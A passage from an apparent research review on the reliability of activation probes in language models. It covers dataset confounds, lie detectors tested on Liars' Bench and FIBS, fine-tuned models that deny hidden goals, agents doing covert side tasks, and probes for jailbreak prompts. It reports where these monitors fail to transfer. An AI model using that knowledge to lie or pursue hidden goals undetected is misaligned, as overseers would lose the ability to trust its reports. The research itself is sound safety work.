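Nayan and colleagues also argue that the internal representation of testing doesn't depend on format. They trained a probe on questions from another dataset and found that its AUROC stayed above 0.98 after they rewrote the prompts, even though the model's own answers got much worse. However, the rewrites they list add the same text to every prompt, such as an instruction to reply in JSON, so whatever cue separated the original prompts is still there. To test whether a probe depends on a cue, a rewrite has to break the link between that cue and the label.

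### When every label has its own source

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied a more extreme confound in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. Researchers often compare types of reasoning by taking each type from a different benchmark. Sahoo and colleagues did this deliberately, using 250 deductive questions from LogiQA, 250 inductive ones from ARC and 250 abductive ones (choosing the best explanation) from αNLI. A probe on Qwen3-14B classified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. A probe for the source benchmark was necessarily just as accurate, because the two sets of labels are the same.

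The αNLI questions have two answer options and the others have four. Dropping αNLI removes that cue, but a probe could still separate the remaining two types almost perfectly. Sahoo and colleagues then used regression to remove from the activations everything predictable from the source, the number of options and the response length. Accuracy fell to 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and they conclude that format explains the entire separation.

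That conclusion doesn't follow. Each reasoning type in this dataset comes from a different source, so subtracting the effect of source also subtracts the effect of type. Afterwards the three groups have nearly the same average activation, and a linear probe would drop to about chance even if the model represented deduction perfectly. Their other evidence is more relevant. They compared the model's written reasoning with descriptions of the three types, and the closest description was the intended one only 42.5% of the time. Separating type from source with a probe would still require questions of several reasoning types from the same source.

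Matched pairs of prompts help separate a concept from its surface cues. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds its probe from 16 such pairs, following Hua and colleagues. Both prompts in a pair set the same task and are similar in style and length, but the wording of one suggests a test and the wording of the other suggests real use. Any cue in the part they share, including one that nobody thought of, occurs equally often under both labels.

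The wording that differs is still a cue, though, so a probe might detect little more than words such as "benchmark". The paper's test data consist of three benchmarks and WildChat, a collection of real conversations, so format again correlates with context and the tests may not reveal this problem.

### What the words already give away

Text-only baselines like Garg's are cheaper, because they leave the dataset as it is. AxBench includes one, a bag-of-words classifier.

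*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) used such baselines to check probes that predict, before a model writes anything, whether its answer will be right. Many question sets mix easy questions about the past with questions about events after the model's training data ends, so a probe can do well by detecting the year. Kazei added 153 obscure questions about earlier facts, such as who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars. Qwen3-1.7B answered about 33% of these correctly, compared with 62% of the well-known questions and 20% of those about later events, so an early date no longer implies a correct answer.

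Kazei then trained four classifiers without access to the activations. The simplest used only the words of the question, and the one given the most information also used the question's subject and intended difficulty. The probe on Qwen3-1.7B was 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best of these over all 784 questions, but 2.5 points less accurate on the obscure questions alone. Accuracy varied by three to six points between parts of the data, so these results are not good evidence that the activations add anything.

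The same check gave clear positive results elsewhere. In predicting whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer, the probe beat the text baseline by 7.4 points in Qwen3-1.7B and by 16.3 points in Gemma 2 2B. In Llama 3.2 3B, the probe for correct answers beat the text baseline by 21 to 25 points on two other question sets. These gains are much too large to come from picking the best of 29 layers, which Kazei warns can produce a margin of a point or two by chance.

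A margin near zero is harder to interpret. If obscure-sounding questions are hard for the model, a probe that detects real uncertainty will usually agree with a classifier that detects obscure names. The model may still represent its own uncertainty, but we can't tell from this dataset.

Researchers can also remove the text that reveals the concept. *Linear Probes Rely on Textual Evidence* (Boxo et al., 2025) did this with probes for unwanted behaviour and found that they got worse. This drop doesn't prove that the probes were only matching words, since the model's own information about its behaviour may be concentrated at the removed tokens. Either way, the probes would be least reliable when a model misbehaves without putting it into words, which is when they would be most needed for monitoring.

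### Objects without their backgrounds

With photographs, researchers can replace the cue directly. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke did this in *Probing the Probes* with the image classifier ResNet50 and 148 kinds of object from Broden. For a simpler demonstration, they first trained a probe for each object, such as a horse, on 50 images with it and 50 without. They then collected 50 horseless images that the probe had wrongly classified as horses, and trained a second probe to separate these from other horseless images.

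The second kind of probe was trained without positive examples of its object, but it still detected the object with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes. The two vectors for the same object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. The highest similarity between different objects in the paper's list was 0.54, for countertop and toilet.

The three researchers attribute most of this to spurious correlations, such as pasture for horses. That is probably part of the explanation, but a horse probe may also raise a false alarm at a cow because cows have legs and fur too. The second probe could then have learned some real features of horses from other animals. The false alarms that the paper reports for "dog" seem to involve features of other living animals. Still, a probe can evidently reach 74% without learning what distinguishes horses from everything that resembles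 them or appears near them.

Their background test is more direct. They cut out each object, put it on a random background and measured accuracy again, calling the result *hard accuracy*. They also measured how much of the evidence for the object came from inside its outline. The table compares some of their methods, with all figures in percent.

| How they found the vector | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy with random backgrounds | Evidence from inside the outline |
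|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 82.9 | 55.1 | 16.1 |
| Difference-in-means | 80.4 | 53.5 | 14.3 |
| Training on object outlines | 63.3 | 59.0 | 23.1 |
| Training on outlines, with the same weights everywhere in the image | 72.8 | 60.7 | 22.5 |

Selecting a method by ordinary accuracy would favor logistic regression over both outline methods, even though the outline methods do better when the background no longer helps. None of the three does well, given that guessing gives 50%. ResNet50 itself may also process the pasted images poorly, so the probes may not account for the whole drop.

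A third measure is less useful. It takes the change $\Delta z$ in the activation when an image is altered, for example by a new background, and checks how much of that change lies along the concept vector $v$, which has length 1:

$$R = 1 - \text{average of } \frac{|v \cdot \Delta z|}{\lVert \Delta z \rVert}$$

A score of 1 means that the alteration doesn't affect the probe at all. Logistic regression scores 0.938 for changes of background, but a random vector would score higher even though it represents nothing. A random vector is nearly perpendicular to any change, so it would score about 0.992 in 10,000 dimensions, and these activations have more dimensions than that. The measure is therefore useful only alongside one that a random vector would fail, such as hard accuracy.

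### A blue jay with a yellow crown

Replacing the background doesn't separate a concept from its cue when the cue is the object itself, like the species in CUB. Testing whether a concept bottleneck model relies on species requires images of birds whose features don't match their species.

Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) made 38,400 pictures for *SUB* of birds with a changed feature, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. When they asked an image generator for that bird, it tended to draw an ordinary blue jay. So they generated two pictures at once from the same random noise, one of the blue jay and one of a bird that the generator could easily draw with a yellow crown. The generator works by removing noise in many small steps. In the early steps, they averaged its predictions for the two pictures wherever these were similar. They then gradually let the pictures diverge and kept only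 the blue jay.

Building such a dataset takes a lot of computing. The process started with 1,485 combinations of species and feature, with 500 pictures generated for each, or about 740,000 in total. A model that answers questions about images checked whether the new feature was visible, and only the 50 pictures per combination on which it was most confident were kept. Human checkers then helped remove unreliable combinations, which left 768 combinations and about one in twenty of the original pictures.

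The standard concept bottleneck model matches about 97% of the labels on CUB's own photographs but did much worse on the altered birds. All figures are percentages, and the last column is the mean of the other two.

| | New feature detected | Old feature correctly reported absent | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on species-level labels | 40.8 | 51.6 | 46.2 |
| Trained on labels for individual photographs | 32.8 | 73.6 | 53.2 |
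| Concept embedding model | 45.7 | 87.2 | 66.5 |
| People | 94.0 | 96.8 | 95.4 |

Bader and colleagues emphasise that every bottleneck model they tested detected the new feature less than half of the time, which they call worse than chance. That comparison is a little harsh, because a network that rarely reports any feature will also miss the new one. One of their networks detected the new feature in 0.39% of cases and never reported the old one. Averaging the rate of detecting the new feature with the rate of correctly not reporting the old one corrects for this, since a network that answered "present" at any fixed rate would average 50%. By that measure, the network trained on species-level labels does slightly worse than guessing, because it so often reports the feature that the species normally has.

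Labels for individual photographs help only a little here, although Saralajew and colleagues found that they made a network focus on the right part of the bird much more often. The concept embedding model, which represents each concept with a vector instead of a single number, performs best but still does far worse than people.

The networks were trained on photographs and tested on generated pictures, which could explain part of the drop but probably isn't the main reason for it. Bader and colleagues used only species that an existing bird classifier had identified without error in ordinary generated pictures, and another model detected the new feature in every picture they kept.

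### Concepts that tend to occur together

A cue can cause trouble without matching the label perfectly, and Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, measured how strong the correlation has to be. They wrote a grammar that generates English sentences labeled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science. The grammar let them control how often positive sentiment and science occurred together in the training data, then test on sentences in which the two were uncorrelated.

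In Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, probes separated the concepts about equally well up to a correlation of 0.5, then got worse, but they still did better than SAEs up to about 0.9. One type of SAE, which learns from the differences between pairs of activations, did about as well at a correlation of 1 as at 0. Mueller and colleagues conclude that with the right method, researchers may not need to worry about a confound unless the correlation is nearly perfect.

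This is encouraging for datasets that are only somewhat unbalanced. It doesn't help with datasets that contrast benchmark questions with chat messages, where format and label always agree. Although the experiment separates sentiment from science, it doesn't separate sentiment from words like "brilliant", because the grammar draws on a limited vocabulary and positive sentences contain the same kinds of words in training and in testing.

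The steering results are less encouraging. Mueller and colleagues set the latent that best matched each concept to a high value and measured how much every concept changed. They define selectivity as the intended change divided by the sum of the changes in unrelated concepts. Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model, the SAE type and the correlation.

The simplest SAEs on Pythia had an average selectivity of 0.29 when the correlation was only 0.1, which means that the side effects added up to about 3.4 times the intended effect. That total covers seven to nine unrelated values (past tense, negative sentiment and so on), so a typical side effect was about 40% as large as the intended one. This is still large, given that the concepts were almost independent in the training data. Balancing a dataset can thus make a concept easier to detect separately without making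 it possible to change the concept separately.

### Protection against unknown cues

A crossed design controls only for the cues its author thought of, and each additional yes/no cue doubles the number of cells. Five cues and one concept need 64 cells, or about 69,000 prompts at Devbunova's 1,076 per cell. A researcher can save effort by balancing each cue against the label without filling every cell, but still has to identify the cues and find or write unusual examples.

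Matched pairs protect better against unknown cues because the two halves share most of their text. The remaining risk is that the edit changes a surface cue along with the concept. If a language model writes the pairs, it may change more than it should. In the Toronto datasets, for example, GPT-4o often changed the topic as well. Pairs that differ in only a few words avoid this problem, but they take careful work to write, which may be why only 16 exist for evaluation awareness.

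Text-only baselines take almost no effort to run and can reveal a cue that nobody has identified. They don't remove the cue, and a baseline that only counts words will miss cues that depend on word order or layout. These baselines are most useful before a dataset is finished, while researchers can still change the examples.

In another test, Devbunova ran both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests for testing whether models refuse. Both probes classified all 920 as real use. Devbunova takes this to mean that such probes shouldn't serve as general safety monitors, but it also casts doubt on the crossed probe as a remedy. These prompts are tests in the same sense as the MuTual lines, because somebody collected them to test models, yet the crossed probe classified every MuTual line correctly and none of these. It had probably learned to recognise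 MuTual, because the first line of a MuTual dialogue, like a harmful request, contains little to show that it belongs to a test.

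## Tests of probes on data they were not trained on

To find failures like that of Devbunova's crossed probe, researchers need data that someone else collected under the same concept name. Deception and harmful requests are good concepts to test because several groups have published datasets for each.

### Liars' Bench

Kretschmar and colleagues released Liars' Bench in 2025 to test lie detectors on responses that open-weight models had actually given. It varies what the lie is about and why the model tells it. Six of its settings are:

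| Setting | What the lie is about | Why the model lies |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed deception | General facts | The system prompt tells it to deceive |
| Soft trigger | The answer to a true-or-false question about a passage | Fine-tuning taught it to answer wrongly after certain phrases |
| Harm-pressure choice | Hazardous biology, chemistry or cybersecurity | The user states a harmful purpose |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | Whether it knows the answer to such a question | The user states a harmful purpose |
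| Convincing game | Itself, such as whether it is human | The prompt tells it to convince the user |
| Gender secret | What it knows about the user's gender | Fine-tuning taught it the gender and to keep it secret |

A false statement isn't a lie if the model believes it, so the labels need evidence of belief. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, describe this evidence for four of the settings. In the harm-pressure settings, Kretschmar and colleagues first used neutral prompts to establish what each model believes. A response to a harmful prompt counts as a lie if the model picks an option that contradicts this belief, or denies knowing an answer it has shown it knows. In the gender setting, a denial counts as a lie if the same model shows in parallel tests that it knows the user's gender.

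Existing detectors that worked in one setting often failed in another, particularly where nothing in the transcript showed that the statement was false. On knowledge reports, one probe for Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.12, far worse than guessing.

### Training on other kinds of lie

To investigate what causes these failures, Moustafa and colleagues added 1,000 examples from DolusChat to the benchmark's usual training data. DolusChat is a set of about 65,000 conversations in which an assistant's deceptive reply fabricates, omits or exaggerates something. They trained probes on Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model, at 20% and 66% of its depth, and tested them on four Liars' Bench settings. The table compares the AUROC of their logistic regression probe with that of a second probe, which was trained on half of the test setting itself and reads the activations after a follow-up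 question about whether the last response was deceptive.

| Test setting | Trained elsewhere, 20% depth | Trained elsewhere, 66% depth | Trained on same setting, 20% depth | Trained on same setting, 66% depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gender secret | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Harm-pressure choice | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

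The activations in each setting clearly contain information that separates the two labels, but a probe trained elsewhere mostly doesn't detect it. More elaborate probes didn't help. The six types of probe trained elsewhere scored between 0.41 and 0.48, averaged over the four settings and both depths. In a separate test on Gemma 2 27B, SAE latents did about as well as the raw activations.

Moustafa and colleagues conclude from the knowledge reports that the model represents a direct fabrication in the opposite way from a false denial of hazardous knowledge. The result may instead come from how the answers are labelled. Under the labelling rule, every lie in that setting is a denial, and the honest answers are presumably mostly admissions, so "lie" and "honest" nearly coincide with "no" and "yes". A probe that gives higher scores to admissions of hazardous knowledge for any reason, perhaps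 because they sound harmful, would rank almost every pair the wrong way round. Adding questions that the model can't answer would help to separate the two explanations, because some denials would then be honest.

They also take the harm-pressure choice results to show that the earlier layer separates lies better. But the deeper probe's score of 0.31 is further from 0.5 than the earlier probe's 0.64, so the deeper probe separates the labels at least as well but ranks them in the wrong order.

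The type of lie in the training data affected the results, but not consistently. At 20% depth, exaggerations gave the best probe for the convincing game, fabrications for harm-pressure choice and omissions for knowledge reports. At 66% depth, fabrications were best for the convincing game and omissions for both harm-pressure settings. For the gender secret, training without DolusChat worked best at both depths. The mixture of all three types never gave the best probe. Moustafa and colleagues ran no significance tests, so some of these rankings may be due to chance, but the very low scores on knowledge reports are too extreme for chance to explain.

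### A separate probe for each type of deception

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) compared probes on ten deception datasets in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, and argue that a monitor might need several probes if a probe trained on one kind of lie is poor at detecting another. They started from the contrast between honest and deceptive instructions that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used. They inserted the same factual statement as the model's answer under both instructions, averaged the activations over its tokens, and trained a logistic regression to tell which instruction came before it. They left out the last five tokens, so the training data usually included activations from "The blue whale is the" but not from the word that makes the statement true or false.

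Researchers trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, the factual statements, the layer and the tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in scores, and the choice of statements explained only 2.5%. On Llama 3.3 70B the figures were 71.0% and 4.5%. The instructions are part of the training data, so the choice of training data mattered a great deal. The results for statements cover only changes in the subject and form of short factual statements.

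A language model then wrote 57 pairs of instructions for them. Sixteen targeted particular types of deception, such as bluffing or concealment, seven were controls, and the rest reworded the general contrast between honest and dishonest. The mean AUROC over the ten datasets was:

- 0.689 for the original instructions,
- 0.721 for the single best pair, chosen on a small validation set,
- 0.797 for the best type-specific pair on each dataset, chosen after seeing its scores there.

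Choosing the best probe after the fact inflates the last figure. To check how much, Natarajan and colleagues chose the best of the 16 probes on half of each dataset and ranked all 16 on the other half. The chosen probe came first again in 45% of cases, against about 6% by chance. So the match between probes and datasets is partly real, but it may not be due to the type of deception, because the datasets also differ in other ways.

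In a second, more direct test of the claim, Natarajan and colleagues generated a new dataset for each of the 16 types and tested every probe on every dataset. The matching probe was among the top three for eight types, compared with three expected by chance, and it beat the original probe for 12. But many of the other probes also did very well on several types, including evasion and forgery. Natarajan and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may partly detect a shared signal of deceptive intent. The outputs of the probes for evasion, exaggeration, forgery and three other types were also closely correlated, which suggests that there are fewer distinct signals than named types.

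Choosing the right instructions still left large gaps. On known facts from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie, the AUROC rose from 0.374 to 0.697, and on deliberate underperformance it rose from 0.518 to 0.657. Probes trained on part of each test dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Some of that advantage must come from cues peculiar to each dataset, but the gap is large enough that better training data could still raise scores substantially.

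### The case for more data

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) introduces FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), a dataset of 163,016 transcripts in 28 families. Exactly half of the transcripts end in a falsehood. The dataset covers only *knowing falsehoods*, statements that the model believes to be false, so a misleading but true answer doesn't count. In the training data, the transcript itself or common knowledge normally establishes the truth, so other researchers can reuse the labels for any competent model.

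Nineteen families, with 76% of the transcripts, mostly take a conversation from an existing dataset and add a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" The label depends only on whether the last answer is honest. For example, "Yes, I was being straight with you" is honest only if the earlier answer was true. In 39,250 transcripts, the last answer is stock text that occurs under both labels, so a probe can't classify these correctly from the answer's wording alone. This is a large crossed design like Devbunova's.

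The main tests used data very different from the training data. In SHADE-Arena and BashArena, an AI agent works on an ordinary computer task, and in some runs its system prompt also gives it a hidden second task. After each step, the researchers add a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", insert "Yes" and then "No" as the answer, and take the difference between the probe's scores for the two answers. The result should be higher once the agent has started on the hidden task. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 in SHADE-Arena and 0.980 in BashArena, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best language models that monitored the agent's visible actions.

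Probes transferred better to SHADE-Arena when they were trained on more data, from 3,000 transcripts up to the full training set of 152,980. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared four types of probe on each of three large models. Going from 39,000 transcripts to the full set raised the AUROC in all 12 cases, and the 95% interval for the gain excluded zero in nine. Most gains were small, with a median of about 0.006. Small gains still matter near the top of the scale, since going from 0.980 to 0.986 removes 30% of the wrongly ranked pairs. The largest gain, 0.175, was for a small neural network on Kimi K3, trained with settings that the researchers had tuned on another model.

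The variety of families hardly mattered once there was enough data. When the number of transcripts was held fixed, drawing them from more families produced clear gains almost entirely at 6,000 transcripts, and mostly in comparison with a single family. With 39,000 transcripts, using 28 families instead of 14 changed the average AUROC by at most 0.005.

One reason may be that the families are more alike than their names suggest. Most use the same follow-up questions, so a few families may be enough for a probe to learn how a model represents a false answer about its own previous turn. The agent tests elicit the same kind of answer. FIBS probes transfer to very different situations, but the questions in those situations are similar in style to the ones in the training data.

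The probes also transferred to lies that a reader couldn't detect from the transcript. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B with fine-tuned hidden goals, each of which denied its goal when asked. The probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of them, but its lowest was 0.63. One version had its goal only when the system prompt described the user as an enterprise customer. At the same cutoff, the probe flagged 94% of its denials to enterprise customers and 2% of its denials to free users. Wording can't easily explain that difference. However, asking the models whether they had responded truthfully and comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" worked just as well across the eight versions (median AUROC 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe).

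### What FIBS inherits

A dataset built from older ones can inherit their faults. Liars' Bench took the statements for its instructed-deception setting from Azaria and Mitchell, and FIBS took 1,510 conversations from that setting. Another FIBS family uses questions about the assistant itself and defines the honest first answer as whatever Gemma 27B chose. Gemma's choices match the original answer key on only 69% of these questions.

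Hollinsworth and colleagues removed many of the wrong labels by generating 455,899 transcripts and keeping only those whose labels language-model judges agreed with. This left 208,145 transcripts before they balanced the classes, and it should have caught many ambiguous statements. They estimate that 0.74% of the remaining labels are wrong, counting a label as wrong if Claude Fable 5 disagreed with it. For 13 families, they had revised the judges' instructions to match how Fable had resolved unclear cases. The 0.74% therefore measures how often language models using nearly the same rules disagree, and people might disagree with more of the labels.

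Filtering labels doesn't remove cues in the text. Gemma 3 27B and a version of it with refusals disabled wrote 47% of the final answers. The follow-up families may also contain a shortcut. When both the first answer and the final one are honest, a model wrote the final answer without special instructions. In the other three combinations, the model received a hidden instruction on what to do, unless the answer was stock text. If the four combinations are equally common, a probe that detected only whether there had been an instruction could classify 75% of the generated answers correctly. This shortcut can't explain the results with agents, where the researchers inserted the same "Yes" and "No" every time, but it is a good reason to distrust high scores on held-out FIBS transcripts.

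Overlap with test sets will cause more trouble as others reuse FIBS, which includes material from MASK, DolusChat and four Liars' Bench settings (instructed deception, soft trigger and the two harm-pressure ones). Hollinsworth and colleagues tested on other data, so their main results don't have this problem. But someone who downloads their probe and reports its score on Liars' Bench would be testing it partly on its training material. Of the settings in the table above, only the convincing game and the gender secret would be new to the probe. The overlap also prevents a direct comparison with the type-specific probes, because five of the ten datasets that Natarajan and colleagues used come from MASK and another is instructed deception. Someone would first have to retrain the FIBS probes without these sources.

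### Leaving one dataset out

Researchers who study harmful requests usually avoid this overlap with *leave-one-dataset-out* testing. A researcher with 13 datasets trains a probe on 12 and tests it on the thirteenth, then repeats this until each dataset has been left out once. Ordinary cross-validation mixes the datasets and holds out random examples. Fomin found in 2026 that classifiers of malicious prompts scored 8 to 16 AUROC points lower in leave-one-dataset-out testing than in ordinary cross-validation.

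David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, applied this test to 13 benchmarks, nine of which contain malicious prompts such as jailbreaks. They ranked the malicious prompts from each held-out benchmark against one shared pool of harmless prompts. They also tried adding a short instruction after the user's message to classify the input as malicious or benign, and reading the activation at the end of that instruction. The table gives five of the nine results for Llama 3.1 8B. Recall is the share of malicious prompts that the probe catches when it wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones.

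| Held-out benchmark | AUROC | Recall | AUROC with instruction | Recall with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | 0.800 | 5.9% | 0.909 | 30.5% |
| mosscap | 0.828 | 4.9% | 0.839 | 31.6% |
| wildjailbreak | 0.917 | 18.0% | 0.961 | 42.7% |
| jayavibhav | 0.954 | 33.9% | 0.935 | 30.5% |
| advbench | 0.983 | 77.7% | 0.996 | 94.4% |

The plain probe missed 82% of the malicious prompts in wildjailbreak despite an AUROC above 0.9, which would suggest successful transfer. Average recall over the nine benchmarks was about 31% without the instruction and 50% with it. The ranking combines scores from separately trained probes, so David and Fomin rely more on the differences between conditions than on the exact values.

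Asking the model to sort the input into "A" or "B", without saying what the letters meant, improved AUROC on Llama and Gemma about as much as naming the real classes did, although naming them gave better recall.

David and Fomin found that in Gemma 4 12B, the difference-in-means vectors for malicious prompts from different sources were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.18. When they added a classification instruction, the average cosine rose to 0.90, although the datasets and the model's weights were unchanged. A vector computed from all but one source then identified malicious prompts in the remaining source with an AUROC of about 0.93, up from 0.74. This matters for the dispute about deception because low similarity between concept vectors may reflect where the researcher reads the activations rather than a different concept in each dataset.

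Leaving a dataset out of training guarantees only that the test prompts come from a different source. Several of the 13 benchmarks cover the same kind of attack, so a probe may have trained on prompts very similar to the held-out ones.

### Architecture and coverage

Some transfer failures have little to do with the concept. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones. Many probes average their scores over all tokens, so a harmful passage counts for less as the harmless text around it grows. The researchers' *MultiMax* probe instead keeps only the highest score from each of several learned scoring rules and adds these together:

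$$f(S) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_j \; v_h^{T} y_j$$

Here $y_j$ is the transformed activation for token $j$, and $v_h$ is one of $H$ learned vectors. Adding harmless text can't lower this score directly, although more tokens create more chances for a false alarm. The change improved results on long prompts, but Kramár and colleagues found that broad generalisation required diverse training data as well as a better architecture. They trained on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, and held out long prompts, existing jailbreaks and automated attacks. The work led to probes that Google now uses in Gemini, but it did not fully solve jailbreaks.

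The variety of training data a probe needs seems to depend on the concept. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) used 10 to 590 generated conversations to train probes for three concepts: whether the situation is high-stakes, whether the reply could harm a person, and whether the reply follows the user's instruction. Checkervarty fitted a curve to each probe's scores to find how many examples gave half of the total improvement. The median was 22 for each of the first two concepts and 164 for following instructions.

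Each concept covers four to six kinds of conversation, such as medical notes or tool use. A probe trained on the same kind it is tested on needs only about 7 to 11 examples to get half of the improvement, for every concept. This suggests that following instructions is not simply harder to learn than the other concepts. The concepts differ in how useful the other kinds of conversation are for training. The table shows the AUROC of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the others, and the share of the full training set's improvement that remains after removing the kind used in the test. These figures are for real conversations, and the order was the same for generated ones.

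| Concept | AUROC on other kinds | Improvement from other kinds alone |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 0.87 | 95% |
| Harmful reply | 0.75 | 76% |
| Following instructions | 0.59 | 51% |

Checkervarty estimates that this difference in coverage accounts for 66% of the gap in data needs between following instructions and the other two concepts on real conversations, and 79% on generated ones. Three concepts are too few to establish a general law, but the method would work for others. Vectors for different kinds of conversation were about equally perpendicular under all three concepts, even though transfer differed so much, which is another reason not to count concepts by comparing angles.

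### One concept or several

The failures on Liars' Bench and the type-specific probes suggest that a deception probe needs examples of nearly every kind of deception, as a probe for following instructions needs examples of nearly every kind of instruction. The FIBS results, especially the transfer to hidden goals and the small benefit from extra families, suggest that it can learn most of what it needs from other kinds of example, as a probe for high-stakes situations can.

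Part of the disagreement is about what "deception" means. Natarajan and colleagues include concealment and deliberate underperformance, while Hollinsworth and colleagues count only false statements that the model doesn't believe. Such statements could form a single concept even if deception in the broader sense does not.

A single successful probe wouldn't settle whether it detects one concept, because the largest FIBS probes have about seven million parameters or more, enough to combine several detectors. Linear probes came within 0.05 AUROC of the larger probes on most of the bigger models, which is evidence for one concept, but on Kimi K3 they scored 0.89 against 0.98.

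A test that leaves out one type of lie at a time would settle whether deception is one concept or several. Researchers would apply one definition of a lie throughout and group the examples by what the lie is about and why the model tells it. They would train a probe on every type but one, test it on the missing type, and compare it with a probe of the same design trained on that type. They would then repeat this as they add more of the other types to the training data. If the gap between the two probes closes, deception is one concept that the existing datasets sample badly. If the gap stays large even though the first probe does well on examples from new sources of every type it was trained on, the word "deception" covers several concepts.

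The comparison needs at least two independent sources for each type, one for training and one for testing. Otherwise the probe trained on the missing type could score higher just by detecting its source, and the gap in scores would look like evidence for a separate concept. Liars' Bench can't provide this by itself, because each type of lie mostly appears in its own setting.

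## Tests of datasets and probes across models

Even a deception dataset with two sources for every type of lie would not show whether results from one model hold for another. "Works across models" can mean that the same examples yield a good probe when researchers train a new one on each model, that a probe trained on one model works on another, or that a conclusion about one model is true of others. Evidence for one of these claims may provide little support for the other two.

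### Training a new probe on each model

Retraining a probe on each new model works well for many concepts whose labels depend only on the text. The Toronto datasets gave similar accuracies on seven models. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) computed probes for truthfulness and sentiment in three models from different companies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. The best probe for each concept in each model had an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.98. Plain difference-in-means vectors from the same data scored between 0.60 and 0.89, so the method made more difference than the model.

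The model must have learned the concept, though. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), four kinds of probe trained on statements about animals all had an AUROC of 1.0 on Llama-3.1-8B. With random weights, the same statements gave AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.58. The animal statements therefore pass the random-weights test, which the film reviews failed in Méloux and colleagues' experiments with BERT.

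Probes trained on the same data can also generalise differently across models. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) tests probes that separate honest from dishonest conditions in five models fine-tuned on wrong answers. Probes trained on TruthfulQA questions had AUROCs above 0.99 on MMLU questions in four of the models, but only 0.91 in Pythia-1.4B, the smallest. According to the paper, the probes may partly detect traces of the fine-tuning.

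Published comparisons can also leave out failures. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) tested a third version of Mistral-7B on *cities* and similar datasets but excluded it because it performed no better than guessing. The exclusion was reasonable in a study of how probes transfer, but such omissions make datasets seem to work on more models than they do.

### Labels that depend on the model

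"The city of Baghdad is in China" is false whichever model processes it, but a model that outputs the sentence is lying only if it has learned that the sentence is false. Labels that depend on a model's knowledge can therefore vary between models. Sadeghi and Becker asked three models 4,000 factual questions, collected six answers to each question from every model, and labelled a question "unknown" to a model if none of its answers was correct. The labels for any two models agreed only moderately (kappa between 0.56 and 0.65). If 80% of the questions are unknown to each of two models and kappa is 0.6, about a third of the questions that one model can answer are unknown to the other. Reusing one model's labels for another would introduce many errors.

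The labels also depend on the number of answers. Five of the six answers were random samples, and a model that gets a question right 15% of the time has a 44% chance of getting all five wrong.

The same problem arises outside language. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The concepts in the study depend on how the agent behaves. Earlier versions behave differently, so the researchers ran each saved version for 1,500 games to make a new dataset for it.

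Tyagi and Heimersheim instead filtered existing examples. For their spam probes, they asked the model whether each email was spam and compared how strongly it favoured "Yes" and "No". They kept spam emails only if the model favoured "Yes", and other emails only if it favoured "No". They filtered their honesty questions with a similar check of what the model knew.

This filter keeps the model's ignorance from looking like dishonesty, but it makes the spam test easier. The model favours the correct label for every remaining email, so a probe can succeed just by detecting which answer the model favours. A spam detector in real use would also receive emails that the model misjudges. The filter counts even a slight preference as knowledge, and Tyagi and Heimersheim plan to try stricter versions.

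Labels about a model's output don't always require on-policy data. For example, probes trained on FIBS worked on Kimi K3 even though Gemma models wrote much of the data, because most of the labels hold for any competent model. But if the labels concern a secret that only one model has learned, the data has to come from that model.

### Learning from a few positive examples

On-policy examples of misbehaviour may be scarce, because a well-behaved model produces few of them and each new model needs its own. Tyagi and Heimersheim therefore trained probes on only one to ten positive examples, with either equally few negative examples or many (1,750 ordinary emails for Gemma 2 9B, 340 honest answers for Llama-3.3-70B). The table shows the effect of the extra negatives, averaged over the five best types of probe, with recall again measured at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

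| Positive examples | Spam: AUROC | Spam: recall | Honesty: AUROC | Honesty: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 | +0.007 | +0.041 |

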